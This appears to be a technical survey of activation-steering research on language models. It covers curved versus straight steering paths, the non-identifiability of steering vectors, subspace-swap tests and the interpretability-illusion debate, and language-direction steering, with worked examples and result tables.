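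The existing evidence comes from one author, one kind of task and one family of models. Kobrosly loaded the two large models with 4-bit weights, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. All the methods ran under the same conditions, so this shouldn't bias the comparison, but the exact recoveries could differ at full precision.

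## Straight and curved paths between days, months and beliefs

In the grid task, several smooth paths led from the corrupt cloud to the clean one, and they scored almost the same. Each point on a path is a separate run, so the model can be steered to the endpoint without passing through the points in between. The choice of path therefore matters only to someone who wants to steer partway, for instance to make a text somewhat angrier or to move an answer gradually from one day to another.

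### Halfway from Monday to Thursday

Natural hidden states, the ones a model produces without intervention, fill only a small part of the space. If they lie along a curved line or surface, researchers call that line or surface a manifold. A position on a curved line can be given by one number, like a mile marker on a winding road, even if the line bends through thousands of dimensions, while a position on a surface takes two.

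The mean states for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a rough circle, with Sunday next to Monday. On an idealized circle with a radius of 1 and evenly spaced days, neighboring days are 51.4 degrees apart, and Monday and Thursday are 154.3 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the center. Its distance from the seven days ranges from 0.81 to 1.22, so it doesn't closely resemble any of them. The point halfway along the arc between them is at the full radius and only 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday.

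The straight line between two days stays nearer the circle when the days are closer together. Its midpoint is at 62 percent of the radius for days two apart and 90 percent for adjacent days.

Moving a state along the arc rotates it about the mean of the seven days, while methods that turn a state toward one concept direction rotate it about the origin.

### One curve for the states and one for the answers

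Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment on such paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", using every starting day and every number from one to seven. They recorded the last token's hidden state at layer 28 of 32 and averaged the states of all prompts with the same correct answer to get one centroid per day. The Wednesday centroid, for example, includes the prompts for two days after Monday and three days after Sunday. After reducing the states to 64 dimensions, they fitted a smooth closed curve (a cubic spline) that passes exactly through all seven centroids.

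They fitted a second curve to the model's answers. Each prompt produces a probability for every day and one for all other tokens together, and they averaged these distributions by correct answer too. They compared distributions *p* and *q* using the Hellinger distance, ‖√*p* − √*q*‖/√2, which is an ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities. The answers also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to the correct day and much of the rest to the days beside it. Months also form loops, but letters of the alphabet and people's ages form open curves.

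Distances along the curve of states correlated more strongly with distances along the curve of answers than straight-line distances between the states did. The correlations were 0.99 along the curve and 0.89 in a straight line for weekdays, 0.89 and 0.53 for months, 0.999 and 0.71 for letters, and 0.999 and 0.36 for ages.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order, with fairly even spacing, will have highly correlated distances, whatever their shapes. For letters and ages, the experimenters supplied the order. For weekdays, they also added four interpolated points between every pair of days, so most of the distances involve points that no prompt produced. The low correlations may be more informative. On a flat, even circle, straight-line distances between the seven days would correlate at 0.99 with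 distances along the circle. The measured correlation of 0.89 suggests that the fitted curve is uneven or bends into other dimensions.

### Steering along the curve

For each pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line. They inserted the state from each point at the last token of 16 prompts and averaged the resulting distributions.

Along the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between days that are not neighbors, an effect called teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the task exceeded that of any single answer.

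They measure how natural an output *p* is by its Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σᵢ√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), to the nearest distribution *q* on the curve of answers. The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the natural output for each day gives that day 80 percent and its two neighbors 10 percent each. If steering produces an even split between Monday and Thursday, the nearest natural outputs are those for Monday and Thursday. The sum is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63, so the distance is 0.46. An even split between Monday and Tuesday would be almost on the curve, because the curve runs directly from one to the other. It would therefore count as natural by this measure even if the model never produces it without intervention.

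The total over the path was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line on weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 on months. According to the appendix, this total is a sum over the 50 points, so the weekday averages are about 0.007 and 0.019 per point, far below the 0.46 in the example. One reason may be that the pairs include neighboring days, for which a straight line stays close to the curve.

The comparison is also uneven because the experimenters replaced the entire hidden state on the straight path but only its 64 main components on the curved path. Keeping the rest of the prompt's own state could by itself make the curved path's output more natural.

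*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) confined both paths to 64 components in the instruction-trained version of the same model. The average distances were then nearly equal (on weekdays, 0.1014 for the straight path and 0.1011 for the curved one). But neither path steered the model properly. The target day was the most likely token at the end of only 29 percent of the paths, and at about 95 percent of the points the most likely token was not a day. The result therefore doesn't refute the earlier one, in which a curve through 64 components did move the answer. A fair test would need a straight path through the same components in a setup where steering works.

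### From the answers back to the states

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 distributions along the curve of answers, such as a gradual change from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for hidden states that would produce them. The search began with a straight line and adjusted it until the outputs matched, without access to the curve of states.

They then measured how closely the resulting path followed that curve. A fit of 1 means that every point lies on the curve. The table shows this fit next to the naturalness scores, where lower is better.

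| Concept | Naturalness score, curve | Naturalness score, straight line | Fit to the curve, path found from answers | Fit to the curve, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This result is stronger because the search began with a straight path and still produced a bend. But a path that must make the model answer Friday and then Saturday is likely to pass near the states that normally produce those answers. The test is therefore good evidence that the path passes through the days in order, but weaker evidence that the stretches between days correspond to anything in the model.

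### A ring or seven separate states

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) is a reply that examines those stretches. It steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2 instead of layer 28, changing the state of the day's own token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Moving around the ring hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. At layer 28 the change was smoother. Few layers remain after that point, so a small change in the state leads almost directly to a small change in the probabilities. Smooth outputs there therefore don't imply that the model represents anything between two days.

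They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the state at layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inward and outward from the ring like spokes. Earlier studies found that natural states tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, although Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why.

If the arcs between days have a meaning, some ordinary text should produce states there. Text that gives the time of day might do so, since late Monday is close to Tuesday. In sentences that gave a clock time and a day, the time shifted the state in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A step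 of the same length along the difference between early and late times, a direction outside the ring, changed it by one to two hours.

When a sentence said that a flight leaves "sometimes" on one day and "sometimes" on another, the state moved inward along one day's spoke, so uncertainty between two days did not fill the arcs either. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. Natural states therefore do occur inside the circle, but in this experiment they mostly lay in the direction of a particular day. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday, by contrast, lies between the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday.

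Finally, the researchers took about 50,000 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The states for each day were widely scattered. To see why, they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the mean of the seven states from each. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. So the surrounding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, as a centroid shift would.

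These results change the explanation for curved steering more than they change its usefulness. Even if the model has only seven separate states, a curve from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, while a straight line misses both. That alone could explain the orderly transitions. But weekdays are discrete, so a ring of seven states is little evidence about how models represent continuous quantities.

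### A belief with a mean and a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous case by giving Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched that distribution. The researchers call this a belief about the mean and standard deviation. The hidden states formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another as the standard deviation varied with the mean fixed at 500.

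They then steered last-layer states from a mean of 300 toward 700, aiming to leave the output's spread unchanged. Along the straight line given by the difference of means, the spread had grown far above 100 by the time the output's mean reached 500. Along a curve fitted through the states for intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100.

The mathematics of the normal distribution doesn't require this distortion. For mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number *x* is

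−*x*²/(2σ²) + μ*x*/σ² + a term that is the same for every *x*.

With σ fixed, μ changes only the coefficient of *x* in the log-probability, apart from a constant. Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 therefore gives exactly a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same spread. After the last layer, the model computes its next-token scores with only a normalization and a matrix multiplication. The distortion must come from the normalization or from errors in how the model approximates the distributions, perhaps for numbers far from the mean.

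A wide spread at an intermediate mean can sometimes be natural. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the list itself from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adapted quickly, but its spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A model should be uncertain when its data has just changed. The straight path is unnatural for a model that has seen only one steady distribution, so any measure of naturalness depends on which natural states the experimenter compares against.

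Following a curved path does not always preserve the spread. Sarfati and colleagues also built a path from linear classifiers trained to recognize each mean, whose steering direction changes gradually from one classifier's direction to the next. This path preserved the spread only between means of about 300 and 500.

### Curveball steering on broader behaviors

Most steering targets lack the obvious scale that days and means have. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) tests a curved method on eight broader behaviors, including power-seeking and humor. The method describes each hidden state by products of its entries, up to the second or third degree, and keeps the main directions in which these descriptions vary. It then takes a straight step between the two class means in this space and converts the result back into a hidden state, which makes the step curved in the original space.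 Finally, it restores the part of the state that the description left out.

The first test of the method used artificial points scattered over parts of a sphere. When the sphere was large, and therefore nearly flat, the straight and curved methods performed similarly. On small, sharply curved spheres, straight steps pushed the points far off the surface.

The results for language models are mixed. The first four rows of the table show how many percentage points steering added to the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behavior. The other four show how much steering raised the score, out of 100, that a judge model gave.

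| Behavior | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
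| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humor | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five, and tied in one. Some of its largest leads are in Phi, where straight steering barely affected the multiple-choice answers. This could be because Phi's geometry is strongly curved or because the straight steps were too short.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the route, because the two methods end at different states. A Curveball step varies in length and direction from one input to the next, so its gains might come from adapting to each input rather than from following a curve. To predict when the method will help, Raval and colleagues suggest correlating, for each behavior, the length of the Curveball step with the distance between a state and its paired target. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviors with clear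 gains in Llama, and at most 0.14 for the other five. The pattern is promising, but it is based on eight behaviors, and they noticed it after seeing the results.

### What a curve requires

Fitting a spline requires labeled examples for every value, the order of the values, and a decision about whether the curve closes. Fitting more complex concepts requires more of this information. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model random walks over the grid as lists of 2,048 words. The model learned which words were neighbors, and its hidden states formed a curved surface. Steering along the surface could change the row while keeping the column, or the reverse. To fit the surface, the researchers needed centroids for all 25 squares and their grid positions.

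Oozeer and colleagues tried to find paths without using labels or order. They trained a network to place hidden states far apart if they lead to different answers, then searched for the shortest path under that distance. They still had to list the possible answers in advance. Their paths were more natural than the straight line for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. This comparison is uneven as well, because only the learned path replaced the whole hidden state.

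Sarfati and colleagues point out that some categories, such as cats, dogs and horses, have no natural continuum between them, so there is no reason to expect meaningful states along a curve joining them.

Personalities are an intermediate case, with many gradations but no single order. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, recorded states for about 2,000 personas in three models and estimated that they vary along 15 to 23 dimensions. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbors and measured distance along the shortest route through these links, rather than fitting a spline. They then tested whether these distances predict which of two personas behaves more like a third. In Llama-3.1-8B, distance along the links was right 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for straight-line distance and 50 percent for guessing. A straight-line distance that gives more weight to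 movement in rare directions scored 64.3 percent, so about a third of the improvement doesn't depend on following a curve. The test also used easy cases, in which one persona was among the 5 percent most similar to the third and the other among the 20 percent least similar.

Steering along these routes produced more coherent intermediate personas than steering along straight lines, mainly where the two paths differed most. Xu and colleagues note that the two methods are equivalent where the states lie on a nearly flat surface. A straight line should be enough there, as it is for neighboring days or for steering all the way to a known target. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether there is a curve to follow for abstract behaviors such as sycophancy and refusal.

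## Testing whether the model uses what was moved

Steering can produce the right answer without changing the variable the model computes it from. Moving a hidden state from Monday toward Thursday might change the day that later layers work with, or it might only make the word "Thursday" more likely. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to find out what the later layers do with the changed state.

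### Many vectors with the same effect

If the later layers use only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional state, adding (3, 0) has the same effect as adding (3, 5) or (3, −40). We therefore can't tell from the output which of these vectors is the concept's direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to real models. For a small push, the change in the next-token scores is approximately α**Jv**, where **v** is the steering vector, α is its strength, and **J** is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each score changes with each entry of the hidden state. If **Jn** = 0 for some vector **n**, then

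**J**(**v** + **n**) = **Jv** + **Jn** = **Jv**.

Adding any multiple of **n** to the steering vector therefore leaves the scores unchanged. The vectors with this property form the null space of **J**. If that space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors fit the same behavior, so behavior alone cannot identify one of them.

**J** may have no such null space, because a vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so **J** can respond to every direction. **J** also differs between prompts, so a vector that does nothing on one prompt may matter on another. To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded the hidden states of 200 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that they varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 dimensions. But 200 states can't vary along more than 199 directions, and the directions along which they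 barely vary may not be the ones the later layers ignore. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions are the same.

They also tested the claim on behavior by adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and scoring the output for five traits, such as formality and politeness. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Effects below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. But in another test, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7.

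The next-token scores changed far more than the trait scores. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed them 85 to 105 percent as much as the steering vector had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed them even more. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the state √2 times as far as adding either one. If all directions mattered equally, adding a vector would have about 0.71 times the effect of a replacement, and in Qwen the ratio was 0.67 to 0.73.

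The later layers therefore used the added vectors, which changed the output in ways that the trait classifiers mostly did not detect. The experiment shows that many vectors can give the same formality score, so no single one should be called the model's formality direction, but it doesn't show that the vectors are interchangeable.

### A task with a known update rule

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task in which changing the state and changing the answer have different consequences. The model reads a list of moves and reports which of eight states they lead to. The moves combine by the multiplication rule of a finite group, either the quaternion group Q8 or the dihedral group D8 (the symmetries of a square). In both groups, the order of multiplication matters.

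In Q8, we can write the states as 1, i, j and k, each with a plus or minus sign. Each move multiplies the current state from the left. Starting from 1, i followed by j gives ji = −k, while j followed by i gives ij = k, so the two results have the same letter but opposite signs. The letter is the visible part of the state, since it depends only on how often each move occurs and the model can read it off the list of moves. The hidden part is the sign, which the model has to track step by step because it depends on the order of the moves.

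Suppose the current state is −k, and editing the hidden state changes it to k while the text still reads −k. If the next move is i, the original state leads to i(−k) = j and the edited one to ik = −j. If the next move is j, the original leads to j(−k) = −i and the edited one to jk = i. After the edit, the correct sign is minus for i and plus for j, so a fixed push toward either sign would fail half the time.

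Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move. They then edited the hidden state at layer 12 of 28, on the token for the current hidden part. The edit was a difference of means, in this example the average hidden state for k minus the average for −k. They kept only the part of this difference inside a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional hidden space, as with the filtered vectors for style and emotion.

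The main score, agreement, is the share of cases in which the model's next sign follows from the edited state. A model that solves the task but ignores the edit scores near 0, and one that guesses scores about 0.5. The move-swap score is calculated on cases in which two moves lead from the edited state to different signs. It is the share of answers that fit the actual move minus the share that fit the wrong one.

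| Model and training | Agreement, Q8 | Agreement, D8 | Move-swap, Q8 | Move-swap, D8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained to write every state | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Same model, continuing its own text | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, trained to write every state | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on final answers only | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B, no training on the task | 0.50 | 0.54 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

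In Qwen, edits in a random 16-dimensional subspace or in the space perpendicular to the chosen subspace gave an agreement of only about 0.02. Replacing the whole state worked no better than the small edit in the chosen subspace. When Qwen wrote its own list of states, its final answer also followed the edit in 72 percent of cases in Q8 and 85 percent in D8, counting only lists that were correct up to the edited token.

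Shih and colleagues also looked for where the later layers read the edited value. In Q8, blocking one attention link at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next sign, removed 94 percent of the effect. In D8, blocking four links together removed 69 percent.

One of the controls adds less than it seems to, because it appears to count the same predictions as the main test. It inserted a real state from another prompt, where a conflicting sign had come next, to check that the model didn't simply copy that continuation. Since there are only two signs, if 0.9265 of the answers fit the edited state, the remaining 0.0735 must fit the other sign. The difference is 0.853, which is exactly the control's score for Mistral in Q8. The same arithmetic reproduces all six of Mistral's scores.

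The experiment also distinguishes between values that can be read from a hidden state and values the model uses. A linear classifier could read the current sign perfectly from the edited token in every version of the model, because the sign is written in the token, but the edit worked only after training on the intermediate states. In Q8, the edit had little chance of working in the other versions, because a classifier found almost no trace of the next sign in their states. In D8, a classifier could predict the next sign with about 75 percent accuracy in those versions of Qwen, but the edit still failed.

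This is the best evidence so far that moving a hidden state can change the value a model uses in its computation. The edit was a difference of means, and it worked because the researchers knew which token held the value and had trained the model to use it. The result doesn't imply that an ordinary model has a similar editable value for anger or honesty.

### A large vector where the natural change does nothing

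Shih and colleagues next tested Function Vectors, a steering method that averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts demonstrating a task. In Q8, adding such a vector produced the target state for 64 percent of new examples, a success rate similar to the edit's. But the vector was 2.2 times as long as the edit, and at most 13 percent of its squared length lay in the subspace the edit used.

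They then tested two word tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. For each query they wrote a correct prompt with ten examples and a shuffled prompt with the same words wrongly paired, such as "dog" with "gato". All interventions acted on the last token of the shuffled prompt. The table gives each effect as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's states at the chosen layer and all later layers.

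| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's state once | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function Vector, as long as the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function Vector, full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The natural change is the difference between the states for the correct and shuffled prompts. The full vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Copying the correct state once, which is a full linear delta, did almost nothing, so the successful vector cannot have worked by recreating the correct prompt's state at that layer.

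The vector may still have created a useful state further on, so the researchers subtracted it at later layers. Subtracting it soon after it was added removed the task-specific effect, so they found no sign that the model had quickly turned the vector into a task state that could persist without it. They also changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones, which suggests that the vector partly promoted particular words.

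In Qwen, the exact direction hardly mattered. Three other vectors of the same length, including another task's vector, had effects between 0.61 and 0.67, slightly larger than the right vector's. A random vector's effect reached 0.18. In Llama, none of these four alternatives had an effect above 0.09.

These results come from one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The single copy may have failed because the last token had not yet gathered the information from the ten examples at layers 7 and 8, and the later layers still read the shuffled examples from the other tokens. The experiment rules out one explanation of how the vector works but does not establish another.

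### Swapping only part of a state

Most tasks have no known update rule, so researchers use weaker tests. One is to replace only the part of a hidden state that lies in a chosen subspace. If **P** is the projection onto the subspace, the new state is

**h** + **P**(**h**_donor − **h**).

If the recipient is at (2, 1), the donor is at (5, 7) and the subspace is the horizontal axis, the swap gives (5, 1), with the donor's first coordinate and the recipient's second. This swap is a linear delta restricted to the subspace.

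Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this to Llama-3.1 70B in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. The model was given examples of descriptions paired with words and had to name what a new description referred to, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, it was right 88 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues looked for a subspace in which the middle and late layers arrange the concepts in the same way, without using the model's answers to choose it.

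They then corrupted the prompt and replaced the part of the hidden state that lies in the subspace with the same part from the intact prompt. At the best layers, around layers 40 to 42 of 80, recovery was 91 percent when they had corrupted the example descriptions, 88 percent for the example words and 98 percent for the new description. Swapping in random subspaces of the same dimension led to much less recovery.

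One test removed the subspace part of the state and kept the rest, to see whether the subspace was necessary. The largest drops in the correct word's log-probability exceeded 1, which means its probability fell by more than 63 percent. Performance didn't collapse, and the drop shrank with more examples, so the model must have other ways to reach the answer. A second test kept only the subspace part, to see whether it was sufficient. Performance stayed near its original level except in the final layers.

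The researchers also tested whether relations between concepts carry over between prompts. They took the difference between two concepts' states under one set of examples, applied a rotation fitted on other concepts, and added the result under a second set of examples. This shifted the model's preference between the two words almost as much as adding a difference taken from the second set.

The random subspaces are a weak comparison, though, like the random noise in the grid experiment. They contain little of the difference between donor and recipient, so swapping them barely changes the state. Subspaces that contain as much of that difference as the chosen one would test more directly whether the chosen one is special.

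Yuan and Su (2026) show in *Beyond Language* how much the choice of score matters. They expressed 18 reasoning problems in prose, code and mathematical notation, and found a ten-dimensional subspace that groups states by problem rather than by format. Swapping that part of the state between two formats of the same problem preserved 90 to 96 percent of the ten most likely next tokens, compared with 44 to 56 percent for swapping the whole state. But swapping a random ten-dimensional subspace preserved about 99 percent, because it changed almost nothing. An intervention that does nothing scores perfectly on preservation but zero on recovery, so recovery is the more informative score. Swapping in part of the state from a different problem would be a better test, because the output should then change to match that problem.

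### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, object that a subspace swap can succeed by creating a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a small network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is their sum, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero. Only the third passes the input to the output.

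Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, giving hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We replace the recipient's component along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the first two units and leaves out the third, with the donor's. The difference between the states is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the recipient's state gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The difference in the first unit, which does not affect the output, has activated the dormant second unit.

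They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. When given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops just as John is handing someone some milk, the model correctly continues with "Mary". They searched for a direction that represents the order of the names using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the output as intended. The table shows how much of the preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100 percent means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

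| What they swapped at the last token | Inside the multilayer perceptron of layer 8 | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Inside the multilayer perceptron, the trained direction had a large effect, although swapping all the activations there slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the perceptron's output also removed most of the effect. The perceptron's 3,072 internal units feed only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output.

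Hidden states between layers, where most steering happens, are less vulnerable. Everything the model computes at a position passes through them, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the swap. Makelov and colleagues also found no direction after layer 8 that leaves all the later components unaffected, which counts against the simplest version of the null-space argument, at least in GPT-2 Small. For the hidden state, they used the three attention heads known to perform the task as a proxy for every component that takes it as input.

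Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

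That calculation keeps the remaining vector at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues swap the whole one-dimensional subspace it spans. The vector gives the full output of 5 when rescaled to length 1. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 after the same rescaling, because the network's output depends on its hidden units along only one direction. The reply is therefore right that the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, though its reasoning is wrong. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this case, since rotating the hidden units exchanges the two roles.

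Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Swaps inside the multilayer perceptron changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as failing to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

The two groups disagree about what an explanation should cover. Wu and colleagues count a route that a swap can activate as a real feature of the network. Makelov and colleagues want to know which route carries the information in an ordinary run, and the −8 percent result from swapping everything is good evidence that this route does not.

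### When part of a state does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 results, swapping only the trained direction in the hidden state removed 140.7 percent of the preference, while swapping the entire state removed 123.6 percent. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how one part can have a larger effect than the whole state. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part moves the score by +4 and the rest moves it by −3, swapping everything moves it by +1, while swapping the first part alone moves it by +4. The larger effect means only that the rest of the state moves the score in the opposite direction.

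Training can favor such parts. Distributed alignment search usually rewards any shift toward the donor's answer, even one larger than the donor's own input would produce. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a sentiment direction trained this way at the last layer shifted the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. In earlier layers, training with the usual goal even produced directions that shifted the answer where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

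They therefore recommend swapping the whole state as a reference, because it requires no training. The edit in the state-tracking task does well by this standard. It was computed from averages of hidden states, without training on the size of its effect, and swapping the whole state worked no better.

### Reading a language and switching it

Researchers can often tell from a hidden state which language a text is in, but the model may not use that information to choose its output language. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested this in seven models. At each layer, Srivastav took the principal component that best separated the states of two languages, then either pushed states along it or removed it from them.

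At layer 18 of 24 in Qwen 3.5-2B, a push toward Chinese made 99.4 percent of the characters in answers to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for a random push of the same length. A push in the opposite direction reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1 percent, compared with 86.6 percent for a random push. At matched lengths, pushing along the principal component succeeded in 24.5 percent of cases toward Chinese and 47.5 percent toward English, compared with 11.2 and 25.2 percent for the usual difference of means.

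Without intervention, 89 percent of the characters in answers to Chinese prompts were Chinese. This share hardly changed when Srivastav removed the component in an early or middle layer, but removing it at layer 24 lowered the share to 17.6 percent. The direction can therefore control the language at layers where the model doesn't depend on it. Those layers may also represent the language in other directions, or later layers may restore it from other tokens. So Srivastav treats the component as one useful part of a wider representation.

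Steering a model into another language can also make its answers worse. Without steering, Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92 percent of 200 school science questions correctly. A moderate push toward Chinese made it reason in Chinese 98 percent of the time and lowered accuracy to 80.5 percent, mostly because some replies had no valid final answer. With a strong push, it wrote in Chinese every time but never gave a valid answer.
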